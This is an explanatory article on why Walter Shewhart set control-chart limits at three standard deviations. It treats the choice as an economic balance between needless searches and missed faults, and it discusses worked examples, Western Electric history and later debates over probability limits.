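# Shewhart's three-sigma control limits as an economic rule for when to investigate

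## What problem was the control chart meant to solve?

A control chart plots a measure of a process over time, for instance the percentage of faulty telephones in each month's output. It has a centre line at the measure's average and a control limit on either side. The people who run the process leave it alone while the points stay between the limits, and search for a cause when a point falls outside. Walter Shewhart, an American physicist who worked for the Bell telephone companies, drew the first control chart in 1924 and gave the full theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931).

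Shewhart set the limits three standard deviations from the centre line. The standard deviation, written with the Greek letter sigma, is the usual measure of scatter and equals the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. According to the entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008), three-sigma limits became standard practice in American industry and have largely remained so. Shewhart defended the number on economic grounds, as a workable balance between the cost of searching for trouble that doesn't exist and the cost of missing real trouble. Cost mattered because of the problem his employer had given him.

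### Adjustments that made things worse

Western Electric manufactured the telephone equipment for the Bell System. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the company learned from experience around 1920 that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from the average could increase variation.

Correcting a machine after every random error makes its output more variable. Suppose a machine cuts rods to a target length, and each rod misses by a small random error that is independent of the previous one. One rod comes out 2 millimetres too long, so the operator sets the machine 2 millimetres shorter. Because the error was due to chance, the machine is now set 2 millimetres too short, and the next rod adds its own random error to that. If the operator makes a full correction after every rod, each rod's distance from the target equals its own error minus the previous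 rod's error. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference between two independent errors is the sum of their variances, so the variance doubles and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent.

Teachers of quality control demonstrate the effect with a funnel. A player drops marbles through it at a target, moving the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss. SPC for Excel, a publisher of charting software, simulated this game on a computer and found about 40 per cent more variation than when the funnel stayed put.

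The result depends on the errors being independent. If each error has a correlation of ρ with the next, the same full correction multiplies the original variance by 2(1 − ρ), so adjusting reduces the scatter once ρ passes one half. A process that drifts slowly can easily have a correlation that high. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected along these lines that adjustment does not often do harm in the continuous process industries, where engineers had adjusted towards a target for decades with excellent results.

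We know what happened at Western Electric mostly from recollection. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who later lectured on Shewhart's methods in Japan, said in a 1989 talk that "the harder they tried, the worse were the effects". NZOQ, a New Zealand quality organisation, quotes the talk in a course on Deming's work. The course dates his first job at the company to the summer of 1925, a year after the first chart, so he was presumably repeating what colleagues had said about the earlier years. The arithmetic makes the story believable, but it can't show how much money the company lost this way.

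Leaving every process alone would not have worked either, because a large deviation, or a long run of values on one side of the average, may mean that a tool has worn or a batch of material is bad. The company needed a rule for distinguishing such faults from chance variation, and it assigned the problem to Shewhart.

### The memorandum of 16 May 1924

Shewhart, then still a Western Electric employee, answered with a one-page memorandum to his superior, George Edwards. *Some Comments on the History of Statistics in New Jersey* (1989) records that Bell Telephone Laboratories, with which most accounts associate the chart, was formed on 1 January 1925, when it absorbed Shewhart's department.

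Edwards had been looking for a better inspection report, one that would give the most accurate information at a glance. In his reply, which Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart attached a form designed to show whether the observed variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were "significant; that is, to indicate whether or not the product is satisfactory". He admitted that the theory was "somewhat involved" and said he had begun a series of memoranda to explain it.

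A biography of Shewhart on the management website Managers-Net describes a hand-drawn plot of the percentage of defective items over time, with lines three standard deviations above and below the mean. Next to a point above the upper line, Shewhart had written that it "indicates trouble".

Statisticians of the day usually pooled their observations and computed an average and a measure of scatter, which discarded the information about when each value arose. The control chart kept the points in time order, so an engineer looking for a worn tool could tell which month to ask about.

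According to Managers-Net, the control chart "did not take at all" for many years at the Hawthorne works, Western Electric's huge main plant near Chicago. Joseph Juran, then a young engineer there and later a leading authority on quality, thought it was a delightful device for detecting change but saw no need for it.

### Chance causes and assignable causes

Shewhart opens the 1931 book by asking the reader to write the letter *a* repeatedly, trying to make every one the same. Nobody can, because the paper is a little rough, the pencil lead is uneven, the hand is never quite steady, and there are surely other influences that nobody could list. Yet one person's letters vary within a recognisable range, and a reader can tell them from another person's. Shewhart called a process "controlled" if past experience can be used to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. A controlled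 process still varies, and the manufacturer has to decide how much of the variation to leave to chance.

The many small influences behind routine variation are called chance causes. (Shewhart first used the term for any unknown cause, but later usage kept the narrower sense.) There may also be an assignable cause, such as a faulty batch of material, which engineers can find and remove. Here "can find" has to mean that finding the cause is worth more than it costs, since with unlimited money engineers could presumably trace some of the roughness in the paper too. The preface of the book likewise describes control limits as a way to show when quality varies "more than is economically desirable". Many later writers use the terms common cause and special cause instead, as Quality Digest (2024) notes in its article on the chart's centenary.

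Shewhart offered evidence that assignable causes existed and could be found. One of the first large trials covered about thirty typical items of telephone plant, which the company produced in lots running into the millions each year. In 1923–24, 68 per cent of the results were in control, and the average fraction defective was 1.4 per cent. Engineers then traced causes behind the months that fell outside the limits. By late 1926, the share in control had risen to 84 per cent and the fraction defective had dropped to 0.8 per cent. The trial had no comparison group of items without charts, so some of the gain may have come from other improvements at the factory in those years. Shewhart called the evidence one-sided because it showed that engineers could find causes when points fell outside the limits, but not whether they could have found just as many behind points inside.

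Researchers testing a cheaper electrical insulation took 204 measurements of its resistance and plotted them as averages of four. Several averages fell outside the limits. The researchers looked for causes, found several and removed them, and in the next series every point fell inside. Because the material was important to the company, they kept looking for causes, but considerable further work found none. This is only one case, but useful limits should work this way, with investigation finding causes when points fall outside the limits and finding none when every point falls inside.

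### Shewhart's example: two kinds of apparatus

Shewhart's first illustration used twelve months of inspection figures for two products, which he called Apparatus Type A and Type B. Inspectors examined an average of about 483 pieces of Type A a month and found 1.09 per cent defective over the year. In ten of the months, the defective rate was between roughly 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. It was higher in May, at 3.01 per cent (15 of 498 pieces), and in October, at 2.80 per cent (13 of 465).

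Shewhart drew the limits on his figure without printing their values, but the inspection counts are enough to rebuild them. If only chance causes act, every piece has the same probability p of being defective. The fraction defective in a sample of n pieces then has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.0109 and n = 483, this gives 0.0047, or 0.47 percentage points. From here on, sigma means this quantity, the standard deviation of the plotted measure when only chance causes act. Three sigmas are about 1.4 points, so the upper limit is 2.5 per cent. The lower limit would be below zero, so only bad months can fall outside the limits on this chart. May is 4.1 sigmas above the centre line and October is 3.6. Both are above the upper limit, and Shewhart concluded that engineers should look for assignable causes.

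Type B had a similar overall record, with 0.95 per cent defective, but inspectors checked only about 149 pieces a month, and percentages from smaller samples vary more. Sigma is 0.79 percentage points, and the upper limit is 3.3 per cent. The worst month was February, at 3.03 per cent, very slightly worse than May for Type A. This was within the limit, and Shewhart attributed Type B's variation to chance. In February, three of the 99 pieces inspected were defective, and one fewer would have lowered the figure to about 2 per cent.

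So nearly identical percentages led to opposite decisions. A manager who read only the monthly percentages would have had no reason to treat the two types differently, and might well have investigated Type B first.

In the Type A calculation, how far a point lies from the centre line depends on which months are treated as normal. The average of 1.09 per cent includes the two suspect months, which raise the centre line and widen the limits. Without them, the average falls to 0.72 per cent and October is more than five sigmas from it.

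### Needless searches and missed trouble

Limits of this kind can give a false alarm or miss a shift. A shift is a lasting change in the process average, and δ is its size in sigmas. A false alarm is a point outside the limits when no shift has occurred, and α is its probability for each point. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a point falls outside the limits when a shift is present. The average run length is the mean number of points on the chart up to and including the first one outside the limits. If the points are independent, it equals 1/α while the process is unchanged and 1/d after a shift.

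All of these depend on k, the number of sigmas between the centre line and each limit. The table below gives them for three values of k and a shift of two sigmas, assuming the plotted values follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. Small counts of defective pieces follow that curve only roughly, so the figures are at best a guide for a chart like Type B's.

| k | False alarm probability α | Average run length, no shift | Detection probability d, shift of 2 sigmas | Average run length after the shift |
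|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 22 points | 50% | 2 points |
| 3 | 0.27% | 370 points | 16% | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 0.006% | about 15,800 points | 2.3% | 44 points |

With three-sigma limits, a chart of monthly figures gives a false alarm about once every 370 points on average, or once in 31 years. False alarms matter more in a factory with many charts. Thirty monthly charts would together produce about one a year with three-sigma limits and about sixteen with two-sigma limits. Each false alarm sends somebody to look for a cause that does not exist, and if they "correct" the process anyway, they bring back the over-adjustment that Western Electric was trying to stop.

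Wide limits delay the detection of real shifts. On Type A's chart, a shift of two sigmas would nearly double the fraction defective, from 1.1 to 2.0 per cent. By the figures in the table, the factory would make the extra defective pieces for about six months on average before a point crossed a three-sigma limit, and for more than three and a half years with the limit at four. Moving the limits out always reduces false alarms but slows detection. Larger samples help with both because they shrink sigma, but they take more of the inspectors' time, which costs money.

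For Shewhart's two products, the choice of multiple changes which months engineers investigate, even though the inspection figures stay the same. With the limit at four sigmas, they don't investigate Type A's October, because only May, at 4.1, still falls outside. With the limit at two sigmas, Type B's upper limit drops to 2.5 per cent, and they investigate its February and November, which had three defective pieces each. Shewhart did not think that statistical theory alone could supply the right multiple, so somebody has to choose it, and the choice needs some basis other than the data on the chart.

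## Why did Shewhart choose three?

Shewhart argues for the multiple k, which he calls t, in three pages of the 1931 book. He spends most of the argument explaining why statistical theory can't supply the number, then takes it from practice in a single sentence: "Experience indicates that t = 3 seems to be an acceptable economic value."

### The argument of 1931

Suppose a factory draws samples of n pieces and computes a figure from each sample, such as an average or a fraction defective. If engineers knew exactly how this figure varies under chance causes alone, they could calculate the probability P that it falls between any two limits. If chance causes could never move the figure outside a certain range, the engineers could set the limits at the ends of that range. P would then be 1, and a point outside would prove that the process had changed. Shewhart argued that this doesn't help, because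 engineers hardly ever know the distribution well enough, and even if they did, a changed process can still produce points inside the limits. Such limits would also be useless for a fraction defective, because it always lies between 0 and 1 and no point could fall outside. Shewhart concluded that the basis for the limits had to be empirical.

He then turned to cost. Even when nothing is wrong, engineers who take N samples will search for trouble about (1 − P)N times, so 1 − P is the false alarm probability α. Raising P reduces these searches but means missing more real trouble, and Shewhart wanted to balance the two. He thought it "conceivable" that each quality characteristic had its own economic value of P, and warned that any estimate of it would be approximate.

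Yet he also thought it obviously necessary to adopt one value that would be acceptable for practically all characteristics. Shewhart didn't say why, but there seem to have been too many parts to work out what a missed fault would cost for each one. A telephone had 201 parts, and the line and equipment that connected it to another telephone had about 110,000 more. The company made most of these parts by the million every year.

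Shewhart doubted that the most economical limits would lie at equal distances from the average. He thought it more reasonable to cut off equal tails, so that chance would put as many points above the upper limit as below the lower one. But that again requires knowing the exact distribution, so he settled for placing each limit k sigmas from the average.

This compromise works unevenly on the two kinds of apparatus in his first illustration. If only chance acts and defective pieces turn up at the year's average rate, a Type A sample of 483 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing the 13 or more defective pieces that would put it above the upper limit. That is close to the normal-curve figure, though all of it lies on the upper side. For Type B, five defective pieces in a sample of 149 are enough, and on the same assumptions the chance is about 1.4 per cent, five times the normal-curve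 figure. So the same multiple gives different values of P on different charts, even though P was supposed to be the economic quantity.

What can anyone say about P without knowing the distribution? Shewhart cited a theorem of the Russian mathematician Chebyshev, which sets a minimum for every distribution that has a standard deviation. The proof is short. Suppose a fraction q of all values lies at least k sigmas from the average. The squared distance of each of these values is at least k²σ², so together they contribute at least qk²σ² to the average squared distance. That average is σ² by definition, so q cannot be larger than 1/k². It follows that

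P ≥ 1 − 1/k².

Whatever the distribution, at least 89 per cent of the points must fall inside the limits when k = 3. The guarantee is 75 per cent for k = 2 and 94 per cent for k = 4, and three does not stand out. The guarantee is also far too weak to explain the choice. To guarantee the 99.73 per cent that a normal distribution puts within three sigmas, an engineer would need limits more than 19 sigmas out.

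Real distributions usually put far fewer values three or more sigmas from the average than Chebyshev's worst case, in which one value in eighteen lies exactly three sigmas above the average, one in eighteen exactly three below, and all the others on the average itself. Averages of even four pieces follow the normal curve fairly closely for most distributions of the single pieces. Shewhart checked his rule by drawing 25 samples of four from each of three artificial populations, one normal, one flat and one triangular. All 75 averages fell inside the three-sigma limits. This suggests that the limits cause few needless searches, but it is weak evidence for choosing three in particular, because limits at 2.5 sigmas would also have had about two chances in five of containing all 75 averages.

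The multiple, k, also affects how many pieces inspectors have to measure. To make detection of a given shift nearly certain, Shewhart chose the sample size so that the shift equals 2k sigmas of the plotted average. With k = 3, the new average lies three sigmas beyond the limit, and at least 99 samples in 100 fall outside. If the shift is as large as the standard deviation of single pieces, this takes samples of 36, since averaging n pieces divides the standard deviation by √n. Keeping the new average three sigmas beyond the limit would take 25 pieces with two-sigma limits and 49 with four-sigma limits. Where testing destroys the piece, as it does with a fuse, this difference in sample size could matter more than the cost of a few searches.

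### Several charts for one product

An engineer can plot more than one statistic from the same samples, such as the average on one chart and the standard deviation on another. Shewhart said that the limits on these charts should then be economic when taken together. The relevant probability is the chance that at least one statistic falls outside its own limits and prompts a search.

His insulation measurements show why a second chart can be useful. The two lowest of the 204 readings, 2,855 and 2,920 megohms, were consecutive. Shewhart grouped the readings in fours in the order the researchers took them, and these two happened to fall in different groups. Both group averages were just above 4,006 megohms, so neither fell below the lower limit of 4,005.8. But the scatter within each group was unusually large. The groups' standard deviations were 679 and 627 megohms, both above the upper limit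 on the standard deviation chart, which works out at about 610.

The second chart has its own false alarms. For samples of four from a normal distribution, three-sigma limits on both charts produce a needless search about 0.6 per cent of the time, roughly twice the rate for averages alone. To bring the joint rate back to 0.27 per cent, an engineer would have to move the limits out to about 3.2 sigmas. Shewhart stated the joint requirement clearly, but his standard procedure, which he called Criterion I, puts three-sigma limits on every figure plotted, however many there are. In one example he charted four for the same product: the average, the standard deviation and two measures of the distribution's shape.

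### How the idea developed, 1924 to 1939

Shewhart's hand-drawn chart of 1924 already had lines at three standard deviations, several years before he published his defence of that multiple. He worked towards the defence in papers for the company's technical journal.

The practical rule in *Quality Control Charts* (1926) was that a product outside its limits needs immediate attention, but nobody need lose time looking for the causes of smaller variations. Shewhart's aim there was to save investigators' time.

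A year later, in *Quality Control* (1927), Shewhart made the limits depend on the manufacturer's chosen standard of quality and the amount of inspection. Once engineers had specified the distribution they wanted, they could use probability theory to estimate how often deviations of a given size should occur. Shewhart distinguished five types of constant cause system and thought that finer distinctions would have little practical advantage. He promised the "most economical control" of quality, where "economical" meant getting as much as possible out of the inspection data.

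By 1930 Shewhart put more weight on experience and described the limits as derived from past results. He wrote in the caption to a diagram of them that art plus modern statistical machinery made it possible to establish such limits, and he changed "art" to "judgment" when he reused the diagram in the book. He also kept a joke about his own mathematics, writing that only evidence that a rule worked could justify it, not "a fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems".

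In 1939 Shewhart defined an assignable cause as one that engineers can find by experiment "without costing more than it is worth to find it". Suppose that tracing a fault takes $500 of an engineer's time, and that removing it saves $50 a month. The fault is an assignable cause if production will continue for two years, but not if it will stop in six months. Shewhart likewise concluded that an assignable cause today might not be one tomorrow.

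The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows what a cause will cost to find, or what removing it will save, until the search is over. A control limit is therefore a guess about whether a search will save more than it costs. Shewhart accepted this, writing that no formal or mathematical method could produce a criterion that would point to an assignable cause in any given case, and that only extensive experience could justify using one. A limit that works for one process might not work for another.

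### What the searches turned up

Shewhart wrote that it was too much to expect his criteria to be infallible, and that engineers would be "amply rewarded" if the criteria seemed to work in the majority of cases.

The best evidence is the trial on thirty telephone items, which ended with 6,000 fewer defective pieces in every million. If the charts caused the whole improvement, the searches were worth making as long as they cost less than those 6,000 pieces. For parts that the company made by the million, the savings could pay for a lot of engineering time. But Shewhart didn't report the number of searches or the cost of a defective part, so nobody can calculate the profit.

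He also gave smaller cases in which a search succeeded. Engineers later found at least some of the causes behind Type A's two bad months. At seven plants that treated wooden poles, the depth of the treatment varied more between plants than the limits allowed, and again they found the causes. These cases support the claim that points outside the limits usually have a cause that can be found. They can't show how often a search found nothing, because Shewhart chose them as illustrations and did not publish a complete list of searches.

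In one example from outside the telephone business, Shewhart obtained 36 weeks of figures on stale bread returned to ten bakeries in the same metropolitan district. All ten had points outside their control limits. The bakery with the lowest rate of returns, 1.99 per cent, also had the steadiest record. Steadiness may have reduced its waste, or good management may have improved both.

Shewhart used data from physics to test whether points stay inside the limits when no assignable causes are left to find. He chose Robert Millikan's extremely careful measurements of the charge on the electron, and assumed that nearly everything humanly possible had been done to remove such causes. He treated the data in the same way as the insulation readings, and every point lay inside the limits. This agrees with the theory, but it is a single, very favourable case. By 1939 Shewhart was reporting that some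 of the most precise measurements in physical science failed the same test. Passing it also doesn't prove that a measurement is right, because an error that is the same every time moves the centre line along with the points.

Shewhart gives much less attention in the book to the other cost, trouble that goes unnoticed. The most useful figures are in a footnote about calculations by F. W. Winters, who had helped him with the theory. Winters considered two samples from normal populations with different averages, and a chart whose limits are computed from those same samples. If each sample has four pieces and the averages differ by one standard deviation of the individual pieces, a sizeable change, the three-sigma rule misses the difference 96 per cent of the time. With twenty pieces in each sample and a difference of two standard deviations, it misses only 3 per cent of the time. The first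 figure is so high partly because the centre line lies midway between the two samples, so each is only half the difference away from it.

On the same page Shewhart considers false alarms when data are scarce. A few small samples give a poor estimate of sigma, and he reckoned that engineers might then search needlessly perhaps five times in 100 trials, roughly the rate for two-sigma limits, instead of three times in 1,000. He wrote that "we can well afford to take this added precaution" against overlooking trouble. He probably overestimated the rate, as Winters's figure for two samples of four was 0.85 per cent. Still, he was prepared to accept about seventeen times as many false alarms as on an established chart, and he didn't estimate what they would cost. This may well be sensible, because a short run of data can't lead to many searches, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that 0.3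 per cent was a carefully tuned economic value.

### Would another multiple have done as well?

Shewhart called three "acceptable", but later writers have sometimes credited him with more than that. The consulting statistician Donald Wheeler wrote in *Why Three-Sigma Limits?* (1996) that Shewhart realised one could control how often both mistakes occur to minimise economic loss, and then developed a chart with three-sigma limits. To show that three minimises the loss, Shewhart would have had to compare its total cost with the cost at other multiples, such as 2.5 or 3.5. His argument contains no table of search costs or of losses from missed trouble, and his evidence includes no trial of different multiples on the same process.

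Wheeler also defends three by arguing that 99 to 100 per cent of the data from a stable process will lie within three standard deviations of the average, and he illustrates this with six theoretical distributions of very different shapes. This is a good rule of thumb, although Type B's chart falls slightly short, at 98.6 per cent. However, the argument covers only how often the limits prompt a needless search. Four-sigma limits would prevent even more of those searches, so defending three also requires an estimate of how much real trouble the wider limits would miss.

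Shewhart could have begun the comparison with his own insulation data. He published all 204 readings, and the 51 averages of four have a centre line at 4,498 megohms and a sigma of 164. The table shows how many averages fall outside the limits at each multiple of sigma.

| Limits at | Averages outside, of 51 | Number expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigmas | 17 | 2.3 |
| 3 sigmas | 8 | 0.14 |
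| 4 sigmas | 3 | 0.003 |

With any of the three choices, the researchers would have learned that something was wrong. Eight points fall outside the three-sigma limits, and two-sigma limits add nine more. Five of those nine lie between the 40th and 48th samples, where one average already falls outside the three-sigma limits. The two groups that shared the lowest readings are also among the nine. So the narrower limits would have sent the researchers partly to the same episodes and partly to new ones. Shewhart doesn't record which cause lay behind which point, or how long each took to find, so nobody can say whether the extra searches would have been worthwhile.

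How Shewhart estimated sigma mattered at least as much as the multiple. He used the scatter within the groups of four, which gave a standard deviation of 328 megohms for single readings. If he had used the standard deviation of all 204 readings, 465 megohms, the assignable causes would have widened the limits as much as moving from three sigmas to about 4.25, and only two averages would have remained outside. In 1939 he described a more drastic test, in which he wrote the readings on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out in random order. No average fell outside the limits on the new chart. He concluded that an efficient criterion depends more on how engineers group the data than on exact distribution theory, which helps to explain why he didn't put much effort into refining the number three.

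The large telephone trial doesn't show that three was the best choice either, because so much was wrong at the start. In 1923–24, 32 per cent of the results were outside the limits. If the counts roughly followed the normal curve, chance accounted for at most 0.3 per cent of the results, so no more than about one alarm in a hundred was false. With two-sigma limits, chance could have accounted for up to 4.6 per cent of the results, and at least 32 per cent would still have been outside, so at most one alarm in seven would have been false. Engineers would have found plenty of real causes with either rule. The trial supports the view that it was economical to search when points fell outside three-sigma limits, but narrower limits might have been more economical.

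As a process improves, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. By late 1926 only 16 per cent of the results were outside, and with two-sigma limits up to 29 per cent of the alarms could have been false. Once engineers have removed every assignable cause, all the remaining alarms are false. Shewhart wrote in 1939 that the probability of a needless search is of secondary importance while engineers are still removing causes, but becomes important as the process approaches control. This would seem to favour narrow limits for a new process and wider ones for a mature process, but he kept three sigma for both. He said that the choice ought to depend largely on what a needless search costs, but that nobody had an exact basis for making it in advance, and he considered the simple rules satisfactory.

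## Is a three-sigma limit a probability test?

A three-sigma limit looks like a significance test repeated at every point, with the false alarm probability set at 0.27 per cent. In a significance test, the statistician assumes that some observations are a random sample from a population of known form, calculates a range that would nearly always contain their average, and calls an average outside that range significant.

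In his second book, published in 1939, Shewhart explained why he did not consider the three-sigma limit a probability test. The distinction affects how to judge a limit. If the rule is a test, a limit with the wrong probability is faulty, and the way to improve it is to calculate the probability more accurately. But if the rule is a way to decide when a search for a cause is likely to be worth its cost, a limit can have an odd false alarm probability and still be the cheapest one available.

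### What a calculation can't confirm

Shewhart described a significance test as deduction. Once the statistician has assumed a population and a random sample, the probability can be calculated to any precision, though the significance level is arbitrary. When a point falls outside a control limit, the engineer infers that an assignable cause is present. No calculation can confirm this inference, so someone has to look for the cause in the process itself.

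A probability test assumes a random sample, and in a factory that assumption is doubtful. In Shewhart's experience, measurements hardly ever behaved like random draws until someone had found and removed the assignable causes, even when engineers sincerely believed that they had made the pieces under the same conditions. A statistician who starts by assuming randomness is assuming what the engineer wants to find out.

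Many tests also ignore the order of the observations. When Shewhart shuffled his 204 insulation readings, the chart no longer showed any trouble. A test that ignores order must give the same result for the original and shuffled sequences, because they contain the same numbers.

A significance test that uses the order of the data can detect much the same trouble as a control chart. Shewhart tried the analysis of variance, a standard test of whether groups differ by more than the scatter within them would explain, on the same readings at the 1 per cent level. It detected trouble when the readings were divided into 51 groups of four or four groups of 51, but not when they were divided into two groups of 102. The three-sigma rule gave the same answer each time. Shewhart's distinction between the test and the chart is therefore mostly about what the engineer may conclude from the result.

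Shewhart's definition of an assignable cause supports reading the three-sigma limit as an economic rule rather than a probability test. Under that definition, whether a fault counts as assignable depends partly on how long production will continue, which doesn't affect the measurements already taken or any probability calculated from them.

### Three pairs of errors

In 1928, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who were developing the modern theory of hypothesis testing, pointed out that any test can go wrong in two ways, by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. Shewhart later compared these two errors with two pairs of errors that arise in running a control chart.

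Neyman and Pearson test the hypothesis that a sample came from a particular population. They set aside the possibility "that the population has changed during its course", words Shewhart italicized when he quoted them. Assuming no such change and random sampling, a statistician can calculate the exact probability of each error for any specified alternative population.

An engineer reading a control chart wants to know whether assignable causes were acting when the factory made a particular set of pieces. He may overlook a cause that was there or search for one that wasn't. He may also ask whether the whole process is in a state of control, so that future output will stay within the predicted limits. In answering that question, he may distrust a stable process or trust an unstable one.

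A process can be out of control even if no assignable cause is acting when a sample is taken. The first eight insulation readings, taken as two samples of four, gave no sign of trouble, and perhaps no assignable cause was acting at that moment, but later readings showed that the process was not in control. Shewhart thought engineers would seldom if ever be justified in declaring a process controlled on fewer than 25 successive samples of four, all inside the limits.

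He held that only Neyman and Pearson's error probabilities could be calculated exactly, because only their hypothesis was about a mathematical model. The other hypotheses are about a factory, where the model may be wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the fourth decimal place of a false alarm probability, but a rough figure can still be useful. A manager can better judge what a chart will cost to run if they know that it gives a false alarm about once in 400 points, and certainly not once in ten.

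### Why false alarms could wait

Shewhart listed four requirements for a control criterion. The last was that the chance of a needless search should not exceed a prescribed value. He wrote that his usual limits would cause such searches about three times in 1,000 samples if the process was in control and the plotted statistic followed the normal curve.

Shewhart treated the probability of a false alarm as secondary until the process was stable, for two reasons. The assumptions behind it don't hold before then, so there is little point in calculating it precisely. It also covers only the searches made when nothing is wrong. It doesn't measure the chance of detecting a real cause, which engineers care about most while the process has many of them.

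A short calculation supports Shewhart. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to a textbook on control charts, recommends judging a rule by its positive likelihood ratio, the detection probability divided by the false alarm probability, or d/α. With three-sigma limits and a two-sigma shift, this ratio is 0.159/0.0027, so an alarm multiplies the odds of such a shift by about 59.

Suppose a shift of this size is present at half of all points, as it might be in a badly run process. The odds of a shift are even before an alarm and 59 to 1 after it, so 98 per cent of alarms are real. With two-sigma limits, the odds after an alarm are only 11 to 1, but 92 per cent of alarms are still real. Now suppose engineers have improved the process and a shift is present at one point in 1,000. Only about 6 per cent of alarms are real with three-sigma limits, and about 1 per cent with two-sigma limits.

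The proportion of searches that are needless depends on both the false alarm probability and how often the process goes wrong, which engineers have to learn from experience with it. A false alarm probability of 0.27 per cent therefore doesn't mean that an alarm has a 99.73 per cent chance of being right. Consistent with this, Shewhart found that engineers almost always found a cause when a point fell outside the limits in a new process, but seldom did once the process was under control.

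Shewhart also thought that probability became a good guide once the process was under control. He published a chart of how long one type of fuse took to blow, using 136 successive samples taken after engineers had removed the known causes of variation. The averages stayed within the limits almost as well as if they had been drawn from a bowl of normally distributed numbers.

### The British alternative

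In 1935 the British Standards Institution adopted the control chart but changed the rule for its limits. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the British set each outer limit so that a point would fall beyond it by chance alone with a probability of 0.001. They also added an inner warning limit on each side, with a probability of 0.025 for each. Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, wrote the new standard.

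For averages of four or more pieces, the British limits are nearly the same as Shewhart's. The British limits leave a probability of 0.001 in each tail, which corresponds to 3.09 sigmas on the normal curve. They would give a false alarm about once in 500 points, compared with once in 370 for Shewhart's, a difference few factories would notice.

Three-sigma limits and probability limits differ more on charts of variation. The range of a sample, its largest value minus its smallest, can't be negative but is occasionally very large, so its distribution has a long upper tail. For samples of four from a normal distribution, the upper three-sigma limit for the range is 4.7 times the standard deviation of individual pieces, and chance exceeds it about once in 200 samples. To reduce that rate to one in 1,000, an engineer would have to raise the limit to 5.3 standard deviations.

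Small counts have the same long upper tail. When faults occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of an American government handbook, uses an example averaging 0.8 faults per sample. The upper three-sigma limit is 0.8 + 3√0.8 = 3.48, so four or more faults set off an alarm. Chance alone produces that many in 0.9 per cent of samples, nine times the British figure of 0.1 per cent.

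The British kept their approach for decades. BSI's *Guide to quality control and performance improvement using qualitative (attribute) data* (2003) gives limits for counts based on the Poisson distribution. Its table compares them with three-sigma limits and includes the chance of a false alarm above the upper limit.

| Average count | Upper three-sigma limit | Chance of exceeding it | BSI's upper limit | Chance of exceeding it |
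|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.37% | 5.7 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.7 | 0.55% | 13.7 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 19.5 | 0.35% | 21.7 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 33.4 | 0.27% | 35.7 | 0.08% |

The three-sigma limits give more false alarms than the BSI limits throughout, but for these averages the total false-alarm risk is at most about twice the usual 0.27 per cent. The risk varies irregularly because counts are whole numbers, and a small change in the average can change the number of faults that sets off an alarm.

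The problem is reversed on the low side. BSI mentions a meter that sometimes sticks and reads zero, and a chart with a negative lower limit will always miss that fault.

By 2003 BSI had also changed its target from 0.001 to 0.00135 in each tail, which is the area beyond a three-sigma limit on the normal curve. The probability in the British rule now came from Shewhart's multiple of three, so it could hardly be an independent reason for choosing three.

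The older figure of 0.001 was no better justified. NIST calls the resulting total risk of two in 1,000 "purely arbitrary" and says the right level depends on how much risk managers will accept.

Shewhart kept to three sigma on economic grounds. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography adds a practical reason, that an engineer could calculate the limits without assuming any particular distribution.

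### The case against probability limits

Deming, who had edited Shewhart's 1939 book, went further than Shewhart. He told senior executives in France in 1989 that minimum economic loss had "nothing to do with probabilities of the two kinds of mistakes". Taken literally, this can't be right. A rule that sent engineers on a needless search every second day would cost more than one that did so once a year, so the loss does depend on how often the mistake happens.

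His more careful argument was that nobody can put a figure on these probabilities because no real process is perfectly steady. Wheeler and Neave (2015), in *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, quote him on this and also argue that the probability approach is circular. To set probability limits, an engineer assumes that the process is stable, fits a distribution to its data and calculates the limits, then uses them to judge whether the process is stable. Wheeler and Neave ask which should come first, the chart or the probability model.

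Some statisticians answer that engineers should start with three-sigma limits and switch to probability limits once the process is stable. Wheeler and Neave reject this because, as Deming said, no process is ever completely stable. But an approximate probability doesn't require complete stability, and Shewhart's fuses seem to have been stable enough. The circularity is a serious problem for a process nobody has studied, but much less so for one with a long record of apparent stability.

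In Quality Digest (2015), Wheeler argued that fitting a distribution is harder than it seems. He generated 10,000 sets of 25 values from a normal distribution and chose the most extreme set. Its largest value was 3.81 standard deviations above the true mean, which distorted a skewed curve fitted to the data so badly that three of the other values were impossible under it. This is a good warning about fitting tails to 25 observations. However, every value came from the same distribution, so the extreme value would have been a false alarm on a three-sigma chart.

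Wheeler also argued that probability limits wrongly focus on avoiding false alarms, because a factory usually has many more real signals to find than false alarms to avoid. The likelihood ratios above support his argument for a process that shifts often, but not for one where shifts have become rare. He later added a note that he had somewhat overstated his case, because he had forgotten that the average and the scatter are enough to determine the shape of some families of distributions. The average alone determines the shape of the Poisson distribution, which is the most important one for counts of faults.

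Wheeler and Neave rely on probability in their own defence of three sigma. They write that the limits filter out more than 98 per cent of the noise for just about any realistic distribution. That is enough to avoid constant false alarms, but at 98 per cent, thirty monthly charts would produce about seven false alarms a year, compared with about one at the normal distribution's 99.73 per cent.

### Why a balance needs error rates

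Flaig (2011), in *Myth or Mythunderstanding*, replied to a colleague who had called it a myth that three-sigma limits are too conservative. Flaig looked at the implications of economic design, which means choosing the limits, sample size and sampling interval to minimise expected cost. William Levinson commented on the article that an engineer needs accurate probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed shift to work out that cost, and that a non-normal process therefore requires a non-normal distribution.

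Another reader, Tom Hopper, wrote that in ten years at several companies he had never been able to estimate the economic consequences of either error, because the data didn't exist and nobody wanted to take the time to guess. Many factories probably lack these figures, and a fixed multiple lets them start charting anyway, but the error rates may still affect the cost.

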